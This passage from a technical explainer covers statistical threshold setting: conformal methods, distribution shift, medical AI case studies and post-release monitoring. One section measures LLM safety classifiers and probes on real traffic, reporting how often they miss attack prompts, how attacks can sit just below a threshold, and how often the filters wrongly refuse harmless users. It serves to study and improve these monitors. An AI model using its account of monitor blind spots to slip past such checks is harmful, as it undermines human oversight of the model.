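Overfitting is a more serious objection for small hospitals. A hospital that uses 20 cases to set a threshold for 90% sensitivity will typically miss its target by about six percentage points by chance alone. If a shared threshold would give it a sensitivity of 86%, resetting is more likely to do harm than good. Repeated resets also tempt staff to choose whichever threshold produces the most convenient number of alerts, which is one reason to decide beforehand who may approve a change. Small hospitals with the same equipment and similar patients could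 instead pool their cases and share a threshold.

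## Thresholds with statistical guarantees and what shift does to them

A hospital with only 20 cases can guard against an unrepresentative sample by choosing a more cautious threshold than those cases seem to require. Conformal methods calculate how much more cautious the threshold should be. They limit a stated error rate without assuming that the model is accurate or that its scores follow any particular distribution. However, they do assume that new patients resemble the ones who supplied the data, and distribution shift breaks that assumption.

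### Exchangeability and the split conformal cutoff

The exact assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order in which the cases could have arrived was equally likely. Patients drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. If a hospital replaces its scanner partway through, the patients scanned before and after the change are not exchangeable, because the new machine's images always come after the old one's.

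Suppose that a system lists possible diagnoses for each patient, and the hospital wants the right one to be on the list for at least 90% of patients. It takes n past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training. It gives each of them a misfit score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. As with the 200 healthy people whose scores set a false-positive budget, a new patient's misfit score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest of the other n is therefore at least k/(n + 1). To make this at least 90%, the hospital takes

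k = 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up

and uses the k-th smallest misfit score as its cutoff. With 99 past patients, k is 90. The system then lists every diagnosis whose misfit score for the new patient is at or below the cutoff. This is split conformal prediction. A poor model does not break the guarantee, but it makes the lists long.

### Limiting a chosen error rate

Other decisions need limits on other kinds of error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average loss over new cases, where the user chooses the loss. The loss could be 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise, or the share of a document's errors that a system misses.

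*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a rule for any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Missed cases qualify, because lowering an alert threshold never causes an extra miss. With n calibration cases and a limit of α, the hospital picks the least cautious threshold at which

n/(n + 1) × average loss on the calibration cases + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term stands for the new patient, whose loss is still unknown, so the rule uses the largest possible loss. If the hospital knew all n + 1 losses, it could pick the least cautious threshold at which they averaged at most α. The new patient's expected loss would then also be at most α, because she is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The rule always gives a threshold at least as cautious as that one. If a hospital has 99 cases and wants to miss at most 10%, the rule allows nine misses, since (9 +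 1)/100 is 10%.

The rule does not directly cover PPV, because the alerts added by a lower threshold can be mostly true or mostly false, so the share of false alerts can fall or rise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two workarounds. A team can replace each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any more cautious one, which keeps the guarantee but may make the threshold much stricter than necessary. Applying the same change to the average loss instead is less overcautious, but the guarantee then holds only as the sample size approaches infinity.

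*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the problem by testing thresholds one at a time. The hospital fixes their order before it looks at the calibration data, usually starting with the most cautious. For each threshold, it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the real error rate were at the limit. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the hospital tests the next. It stops at the first failure and uses one that passed. It can choose an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

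The table below compares the two methods for the hospital with 99 cases. Its last column gives the false-positive rate at the average miss rate in the blood test example.

| Method | Misses allowed among the 99 | Average real miss rate | Chance that the real miss rate exceeds 10% | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 10% | 46% | 24% |
| Learn then Test, 95% confidence | 4 | 5% | 2.5% | 36% |

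Conformal risk control guarantees only the average miss rate over all the samples a hospital might have drawn. If 100 hospitals used it with 99 cases each, about 46 would miss more than 10% of their cases. Learn then Test makes such a result rare, but it produces 50% more false alarms. The hospital with 20 cases can't use it, because a threshold with a real miss rate of 10% would still have a 12% chance of catching all 20. The hospital would need at least 29 cases to bring that chance below 5%.

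### Subgroups and individual patients

Neither method gives a guarantee for each patient. Suppose again that half of the cases in the blood test example are at an early stage, with scores averaging 1 instead of 2. A threshold that catches 90% of all cases catches about 97% of the advanced ones and 83% of the early ones, but the calculation doesn't show this difference. A guarantee for one patient would require many others with exactly the same inputs, and a hospital seldom has even one such patient.

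A hospital can calibrate each subgroup separately if it has enough data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much it needs for a system that must be right in at least 90% of the cases it answers. The number of cases needed per subgroup depends far more on how close the system's true accuracy is to 90% than on the number of subgroups. If accuracy is 95%, the hospital needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of showing that the system meets the requirement. Doing the same for 50 subgroups at once takes 450 in each, or 13,407 in each if accuracy is only 91%.

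### What shift breaks

A guarantee can hold under one kind of shift and fail under another. Under pure label shift, a limit on the share of true cases missed still holds, but a limit on the share of alerts that are false is no longer guaranteed.

If a machine in the blood test example starts to read 0.5 too low, a threshold that missed 10% of cases will miss 22%. More calibration data from before the fault would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a threshold that is now wrong. The stricter threshold from Learn then Test would go from missing 5% to missing 13%. That also exceeds the 10% limit, but by less, because its miss rate started below the limit.

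Covariate shift can do similar damage. Suppose the list of diagnoses omits the right one for 6% of younger patients and 26% of older ones. The overall omission rate is then 10% in a hospital where 20% of patients are older, but 16% in one where half are.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair this by giving more weight to the calibration patients who resemble the new population. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, meaning how common patients with inputs x are in the new setting divided by how common they were in the old one. Each calibration patient then counts for a share of

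w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new)]

instead of 1/(n + 1). The hospital adds up these shares from the smallest misfit score upwards, and the score at which they reach 90% is the cutoff. The new patient's own share goes at the very top, as if her misfit score were infinite.

With 80 younger and 20 older calibration patients and a new population split evenly, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the younger and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the older, so each older patient counts four times as much as a younger one. If the new patient belonged to a group with a weight of 12, her share of the total weight would be 12/112, or 11%. The calibration patients' shares would then add up to only 89%, short of the required 90%, and the system would have to list every possible diagnosis for her. That result is appropriate when the calibration data contain almost nobody like her, but it doesn't help her doctor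 narrow down the diagnosis.

Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer people. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) estimates the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 patients here, this gives 100²/156.25, or 64. Formal bounds can be far more pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one rare group has a weight of 21 and everyone else about 0.99. Bounds that depend on the largest weight effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21, whereas the rule of thumb reduces it by only about a sixth. The paper also shows that a team can turn the weighted method's average guarantee into a high-probability one by aiming for a stricter level than it needs.

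*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same idea to label shift, with weights based on the change in each outcome's frequency. The proof needs the true weights in both cases, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls the key assumption. A hospital normally has to estimate the weights, as PAPE does, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. Under pure concept shift every weight is 1, so reweighting has no effect.

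### Adjusting after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without any model of the shift. Their method changes the cutoff after each outcome:

a[t+1] = a[t] + g × (α − err[t])

Here α is the error rate the hospital wants, a[t] is the working level it uses to set the cutoff for patient t, and g is the step size. The value of err[t] is 1 if the list omitted the right diagnosis and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.10 and g = 0.01, an error lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next list longer, and a success raises it by 0.001. The changes cancel out when there are nine successes for each error, which is the 10% error rate the hospital wants.

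The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes in a. After T patients, the total change is g × T × (α − average error rate). But a can't move far beyond 0 or 1. If it falls to 0, the system lists everything and makes no errors, so a rises again. If it reaches 1, the list is empty and a has to fall. Starting from 0.10, the average error rate is therefore within 0.91/(0.01 × T), or 91/T, of the target. That is about nine percentage points after 1,000 patients and one after 10,000, whatever happens to the data.

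*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of patients. A system that listed every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth would meet it but be useless. The guarantee could also hold even if most of the errors fell in the weeks after a shift.

The method needs the outcome of each case soon after the decision. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the working level would at first fall by an average of 0.001 per patient, so about ten outcomes would take it from 0.10 to 0.09. If outcomes take a month to arrive, the adjustment is also delayed by a month.

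### Abstention and its cost

When no threshold makes every decision reliable enough, a system can decide only the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) starts from an ideal classifier that is right 90% of the time and ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so it could answer 90% of cases without error. Real classifiers fall short of this, partly because they rank their answers imperfectly, and recalibration does little to improve the ranking.

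Raising the accuracy target sends more work back to people, and the increase can be steep. Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chooses which software function to call and is right 83% of the time. When they required 80% of the answered requests to be right, the system could answer 79% of all requests. When they required 90%, it could answer only 17%. A skin lesion classifier that was 86% accurate overall could answer everything at the 80% target and 52% at the 90% target. A more accurate model for moderating online comments could answer 97% at the 90% target.

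Abstention also becomes less effective under shift. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on altered photographs and on cancer-tissue images from a different hospital. As the alterations got stronger, accuracy on the answered cases fell further below the ideal, because the classifiers now gave high confidence to many inputs they misclassified. If a hospital relies on abstention to handle unfamiliar patients, the system may therefore abstain on too few of them.

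### A request classifier under two kinds of shift

Priye and colleagues tested the repairs on a classifier that sorts requests to a virtual assistant, such as a request to check a bank balance. Some requests are out of scope, meaning the assistant has no function for them. The system had to be right on at least 90% of the requests it answered. They trained five models and ran each test 30 times per model.

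When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75.3% at the old threshold. This was a pure label shift, so reweighting could work. With the exact weights, the share rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated by a classifier, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its answers were correct. A team using the estimated weights would have exceeded its limit without knowing it.

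To create a concept shift, the researchers turned some of the confident right answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting had nothing to work with, so they set new thresholds with freshly labelled requests. At a severity of 5%, this brought the share of right answers to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed in any repetition and the system answered nothing. That is what one would expect, because raising the threshold can't remove errors that lie among the most confident answers. (The shares of right answers leave out any repetition in which the system answered nothing, while the shares of requests answered include them.)

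They also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for problems at 40 points, with a Bonferroni correction for the repeated tests. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a concept shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. A shift of that size would push a system that is right 91% of the time below its 90% limit, and its operators would probably not find out until it had answered many more requests. The shift may not matter much to a system whose accuracy is well above its limit.

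### Thresholds moved between kinds of medical text

Slack can protect a threshold even when no guarantee applies. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a system that checks summaries of medical texts written by language models. It marks summary sentences that the source doesn't support (hallucinations) and source sentences that the summary seems to have wrongly left out (omissions). They used conformal risk control to limit the share of documents with at least one unmarked hallucination to 15%, and Learn then Test to limit the average share of omissions left unmarked to 15% with 95% confidence.

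They calibrated the omission thresholds on each of five collections, including doctors' conversations with patients, X-ray reports and discharge notes, and applied them unchanged to the other four. The average share of unmarked omissions stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds probably transferred this well because they were very cautious to begin with. They left only 2% to 10% of omissions unmarked on the collections used to calibrate them, so the error could rise a good deal before it reached the limit. This caution gives clinicians more to read. In the three collections with the longest documents, the system marked between 62% and 72% of all source sentences for review.

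The hallucination threshold had a smaller margin. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated it on short discharge notes and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of documents had an unmarked hallucination, compared with 12.7% when they split the notes at random. The hospital, software and language model were the same, but longer documents have more sentences in which the system can miss a hallucination.

The study also shows that changing the decision rule after calibration can cancel a guarantee. The omission check marks a sentence only if its scores for importance and for absence from the summary are both high enough. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added the absence condition, the share of unmarked omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. A hospital makes the same kind of mistake if it calibrates an alert and then silences repeat alerts.

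All of these error rates depend on who defines an error. The language model GPT-5 supplied the calibration labels. On 15 of the doctor-patient conversations, the share of unmarked omissions was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. The sample is small, but the gap is as wide as some of the gaps between definitions of sepsis.

Bedi and colleagues compared marking individual sentences with withholding whole summaries. Marking 8% to 24% of the summary sentences met the limit on hallucinations and left the clinician with a draft to correct. To meet the same limit, abstention would have withheld 28% to 84% of summaries, many of them without any hallucination.

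### Dismissing mammograms without a radiologist

In breast screening, a system could save radiologists work by dismissing the lowest-scoring mammograms unread. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. During training, they repeatedly recalculated the dismissal threshold and penalised the model for cancers that scored near or below it. They then calculated a 99% confidence upper limit on the share of dismissed women who have cancer.

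They trained one version on American and Australian mammograms and tested it on a screening programme in Newfoundland, Canada. They chose a new threshold on 20% of the Newfoundland cases instead of reusing the old one, aiming to send at least 98% of cancers to the radiologists, and tested the new threshold on the other 80%. The system dismissed 12.95% of those cases, and the upper limit was 1.06%. A version with ordinary training missed the 98% target.

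These figures imply that the system dismissed about 621 women, one of whom had cancer. It kept more than 99% of the 119 cancers in the test, but some of that was luck. The 20% used to choose the threshold contained only 30 cancers, so keeping 98% of them meant placing the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. By the ranking argument behind the conformal cutoff, a new cancer has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring lower still, so the procedure keeps about 97% of cancers on average, below its 98% target. Shafie and colleagues also published a limit only when the test cases met the target too, which makes the procedure look slightly better than it is.

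The 1.06% limits the cancer rate among dismissed women but does not guarantee that the system keeps 98% of cancers. Six cancers among the 621 would have been within the limit, even though they would have been 5% of the cancers in the test. How strict the limit is also depends on the prevalence. In Newfoundland, 2.5% of the cases had cancer, so 1.06% is well below the overall rate. In the London silent trial of Google's system, only 0.8% did, so a programme there could have met the same limit by dismissing women at random.

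All of the Newfoundland mammograms came from one type of GE machine built between 2008 and 2010. A programme with newer machines would have to choose its own threshold and calculate its own limit. At London's cancer rate, it would need mammograms from about 3,750 women to find another 30 cancers.

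## Safety classifiers for language models on real user traffic

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to block dangerous requests or pass them to a reviewer. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate affects many people. Researchers set one detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged 27.2% of the harmless prompts collected from real users. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce 272,000 false flags instead of 50,000.

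### From a request to a score

A text classifier is a language model that developers have trained to read a request, and sometimes the reply, and estimate the probability that it is harmful. A probe is a cheaper alternative that uses the chatbot's own activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe turns them into a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

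Here x is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The chatbot has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The paper's probe, built at Anthropic, averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it.

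Developers can set the threshold so that the classifier flags no more than a chosen share, such as 5%, of a collection of harmless prompts. This limit on false positives holds only for harmless prompts like the ones in that collection.

The method also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which left hardly any room to adjust the threshold. With its false-positive rate limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

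### Curated prompts and real ones

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether such a budget holds on real traffic. They ran five detectors on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Four detectors used a model's internal signals, and the fifth flagged text that a language model predicts poorly (high perplexity). They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages from real chatbot users.

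A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. Another detector, GradSafe, flagged 30.4% of them on one model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts.

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, as in the example of the 200 healthy people. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely push the measured false-flag rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. When they set MTK's threshold on a ToxicChat sample as small as the Dolly one, it produced fewer false flags than the Dolly threshold, so sample size was not the main problem.

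Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that the researchers had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text when building the detectors. The cough detector had a similar flaw, because its reference and cutoff came from the same recordings. But GradSafe and the perplexity detector also exceeded the budget on every model, so the reuse of Dolly cannot be the whole explanation. Some WildChat prompts may not have been harmless, since an automated system labeled them, but removing the ones with obvious signs of an attack made little difference.

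### What a new threshold costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, which brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The higher thresholds also caught fewer attacks. These are the results for one of the chat models, Llama-2, averaged over twelve kinds of attack:

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, new 5% threshold | Attacks caught, new 1% threshold | AUROC |
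|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 97% | 57% | 13% | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 0.95 |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 78% | 70% | 22% | 0.94 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62% | 49% | 8% | 0.89 |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34% | 25% | 17% | 0.57 |

The linear probe appeared to catch 95% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, but catching that many meant flagging a fifth of harmless real prompts. When its actual false-positive rate on real prompts was near 5%, it caught 71% of attacks.

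Even a 5% false-positive rate would be too high for a system that blocks requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then in a million requests the linear probe with its new threshold would catch about 705 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag about 40,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

When limited to a 1% false-positive rate, none of the internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any of the chat models. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.96, but caught only 17% of attacks at that limit. AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate, including ones far too high to use.

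Detection also varied widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. For one kind, MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, with the same AUROC, it would have caught about 73%. Most of these attacks scored just below the threshold, and lowering it to give a false-positive rate of 7.6% would have caught all of them.

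Detection depended on the reference prompts as well as the threshold. When the researchers replaced some of MTK's harmful examples with ones resembling an attack it had missed, its detection rate for that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. Its average detection rate for the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%, and on another chat model it fell from 47% to 10%. A company that updates a detector in this way therefore needs to retest it on every kind of attack.

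These results may not carry over to the classifiers that large companies use. The chat models were old and small, and the researchers had to adapt some detectors to models they weren't designed for. The study also measured how many attack prompts the detectors caught, not how much harm they prevented. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

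### Differences within real traffic

Setting the threshold on real prompts helps, but one collection of real prompts can differ from another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly did, but still did not give exactly the intended false-positive rate.

A change in format can greatly increase false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a filter that uses text similarity to check the replies of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. If new replies had been exchangeable with those, about 0.5% would have triggered an alarm. After the request templates and source formats changed, the filter flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. The strict threshold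 had also reduced detections on the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

Classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a person have a similar problem. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier with a confidence threshold that let it decide 80% of cases in the development data. On three new benchmarks, it decided only 34% to 42%. A company with enough reviewers for 20 of every 100 cases would have had to review 58 to 66. Training the classifier to give better-calibrated confidence scores brought the share it decided back up to about three-quarters.

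Mixed traffic can also cause false alarms in a test for distribution shift. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier. The test detected 87% of artificial shifts, most of which replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones. On varied production traffic, however, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the test on representative traffic. A few programming questions in a row after a series of recipes can look like a shift even when the overall mix of traffic has not changed.

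### Refusal rates at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more figures from live traffic than most companies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early system for blocking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With its thresholds set for maximum protection, the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, which would have made it unusable. An improved version refused about 1.74%.

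A third version, limited to chemical weapons, used the thresholds that caught the most attacks within several false-positive limits. The limits included 5% for single WildChat messages and a 0.5-percentage-point increase for longer WildChat conversations. In 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues set two later systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, the systems refused less, 0.073% and 0.038%. One likely reason is that the 0.1% budget was already based on real conversations, and another is that few users ask about anything close to these weapons. Some of the refusals correctly blocked dangerous requests, so the false-positive rates were lower still.

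Their newest system works in two stages. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores on the log-odds scale, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and compares the result with a second threshold. In a month-long silent trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The probe can have a low threshold without annoying users, because a false alarm at the first stage adds only some extra computing.

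A classifier can have a low false-positive rate on average but a higher one for specialists. Sharma and colleagues report that their chemical-weapons system raised the false-positive rate more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so chemists could encounter refusals that few other users see.

### Long prompts and long conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count about 100 times as much as a false positive under these weights. The team chose the thresholds using data that contained only short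 prompts.

They then measured false positives on short prompts, on prompts that mostly ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks:

| Probe | Short ordinary prompts | Long ordinary prompts | Short look-alikes | Look-alike conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
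| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

All three had a false-positive rate of about 1% on short ordinary prompts, but on long ones the rate ranged from 1.2% to 82.1%. One likely reason is that a probe that looks for the highest score has more chances to find one in a longer prompt. Suppose that each token in a harmless prompt has an independent chance q of exceeding the threshold. The probability of a false flag in a prompt of n tokens is then

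1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a probe that flags text by its maximum token score has a false positive rate of 1% for 1,000 tokens, the rate is about 10% for 10,000 tokens and 63% for 100,000. Google's selected probe also uses a maximum, but it first takes weighted averages over ten tokens, which makes it less sensitive to a single high score.

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The results for conversations are less certain because the percentages in that column are all consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, in which 11.5% would be seven false flags.

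### What the companies do not disclose

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but their published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues do not give their newest system's numerical thresholds, the share of its refusals that were justified, or its refusal rates by language or conversation length. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details for security. Security is a good reason to keep a threshold secret, but a less convincing reason to withhold refusal rates by language.

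When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards would switch fewer than 5% of sessions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that users, including an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology, soon complained of many false positives, and that Anthropic did not fully explain how the filters worked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the model later answered it normally. These anecdotes show that the safeguards made mistakes, but they don't establish how often.

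The 5% is also hard to compare with the earlier 0.05%, because the 5% is a share of sessions and the 0.05% is a share of requests. If each session contained 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering the filter, a rate of 0.26% per request would affect 5% of sessions. The new filters also covered more subjects and switched users to another model instead of refusing to answer.

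Anthropic also checks conversations after Claude has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the model a short instruction to assess the conversation it has just had. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not count harmful conversations that both missed.

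A rate of 1%, or 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, would be high for a filter that blocks requests. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these flags only mark conversations for further investigation. Each assessment includes a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many flagged conversations a person reads.

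## Monitoring outcomes after release and controlling threshold changes

A threshold that passes every test before release can still fail later, and monitoring the inputs can't reveal every failure. A hospital therefore needs to track patients' outcomes after each decision. It also needs rules for when to change the threshold and who may change it.

### What to record about each alert

For each alert, the hospital can store the score, the threshold, the model version, the machine or laboratory that supplied the data, and the outcome. It can use these records to calculate the PPV and the number of alerts per day, overall and for each machine or department. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends tracking how often clinicians override the system and how many further investigations it causes, and warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one generation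 of devices.

Researchers have published little guidance on which monitoring measures to choose. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline, which included little about specific measures or statistical methods. Most sources used familiar measures such as the AUROC, sensitivity and PPV but gave few reasons for choosing them.

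To find missed cases, the hospital also has to review some patients whom the system did not flag. In the original blood test example, 921 of every 1,000 people are unflagged, and 18 of those are cases. A random review of 200 unflagged people would find about four cases. Reviewers can find more by sampling heavily from people just below the threshold, but the hospital then has to give those people less weight when it estimates sensitivity.

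Delayed outcomes can bias the PPV. Suppose an alert counts as true if the patient deteriorates within seven days. The hospital may learn on the first day that an alert was true, but it can't call an alert false until the week is over. If it counts the alerts from yesterday whose outcomes are already known, it adds only true alerts, and the PPV looks too high. It should group alerts by the day the system issued them and leave out each group until seven days have passed since the group's last alert.

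Missing outcomes add uncertainty that a larger sample does not remove. If 20 of 100 alerts are true, 60 are false and 20 have unknown outcomes because the patients moved to another hospital, the PPV among known outcomes is 25%, but the true PPV could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Successful treatment can also lower the recorded PPV.

A second model can estimate some of the missing outcomes if people check a sample of its answers. Zhang and colleagues use this idea to track a deployed model's average error over time while limiting false alarms. Suppose a hospital's second model estimates that 22% of 1,000 alerts were true. In a random sample of 100 of those alerts, it estimates 24%, but reviewers find 19%. The hospital can subtract this five-point overestimate from the overall figure, which gives 17%.

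Some researchers now use language models to judge medical outputs, but these judges need checking too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, 13 of which had no validation by human experts. If a company updates the judge, the recorded PPV can change even though the alerts are as good as before.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

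Suppose that an alert has had a PPV of 25% and the hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 20%. For a single planned test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80)]² / (0.25 − 0.20)²

or about 560 alerts with known outcomes. At ten alerts a day, that takes eight weeks.

Few hospitals would want to wait eight weeks before looking at the results. But if a hospital tests each week's alerts separately at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the alerts to date each week lowers that chance to about one in three, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. The chance still keeps growing for as long as the hospital keeps testing.

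### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is an old method from factory quality control that allows a check after every case. The hospital chooses an acceptable PPV, here 25%, and an unacceptable one, here 20%. Each resolved alert then gets a score that measures which of the two it fits better:

false alert: ln(0.80/0.75) = +0.065

true alert: ln(0.20/0.25) = −0.223

The hospital adds the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

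new total = max(0, old total + score)

At a PPV of 25%, there are three false alerts for each true one, so the total falls by about 0.03 with every four alerts and tends to stay near zero. At 20%, there are four false alerts for each true one, and the total rises by about 0.035 with every five alerts. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen limit. The total cannot fall below zero, so a good year cannot push it low enough to hide a later decline.

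With a limit of 3.3, a standard approximation gives these average times to an alarm:

| Real PPV | Resolved alerts until the alarm | Time at ten alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | 3,500 | 50 weeks |
| 22.5% | 800 | 11 weeks |
| 20% | 350 | 5 weeks |
| 12.5% | 115 | 12 days |

The CUSUM usually detects the fall to 20% sooner than the planned test would, but it also produces about one false alarm a year. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but slow detection. If ten departments each had ten alerts a day and ran their own chart with this limit, the hospital would have about ten false alarms a year. The wait for outcomes adds to all these detection times, so with a 30-day outcome the five weeks become more than nine.

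The calculation assumes that alerts are independent. Repeated alerts about one patient would make the total jump, so the hospital should count each patient once.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value when the hospital checks the results once, at a time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however often the hospital checks.

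One way to build it is to let an imaginary gambler bet against every possible PPV. Suppose that k of the first n resolved alerts were true. For a candidate PPV of p, calculate

M(p) = [average of q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k) over all q from 0 to 1] / [p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)]

The denominator is the probability of this sequence of outcomes if the PPV is p, and the numerator is the average of that probability over all possible PPVs. M(p) is the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1. If p is the true PPV, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that his wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore rule out every p for which M(p) has reached 20, and the remaining values form the confidence sequence.

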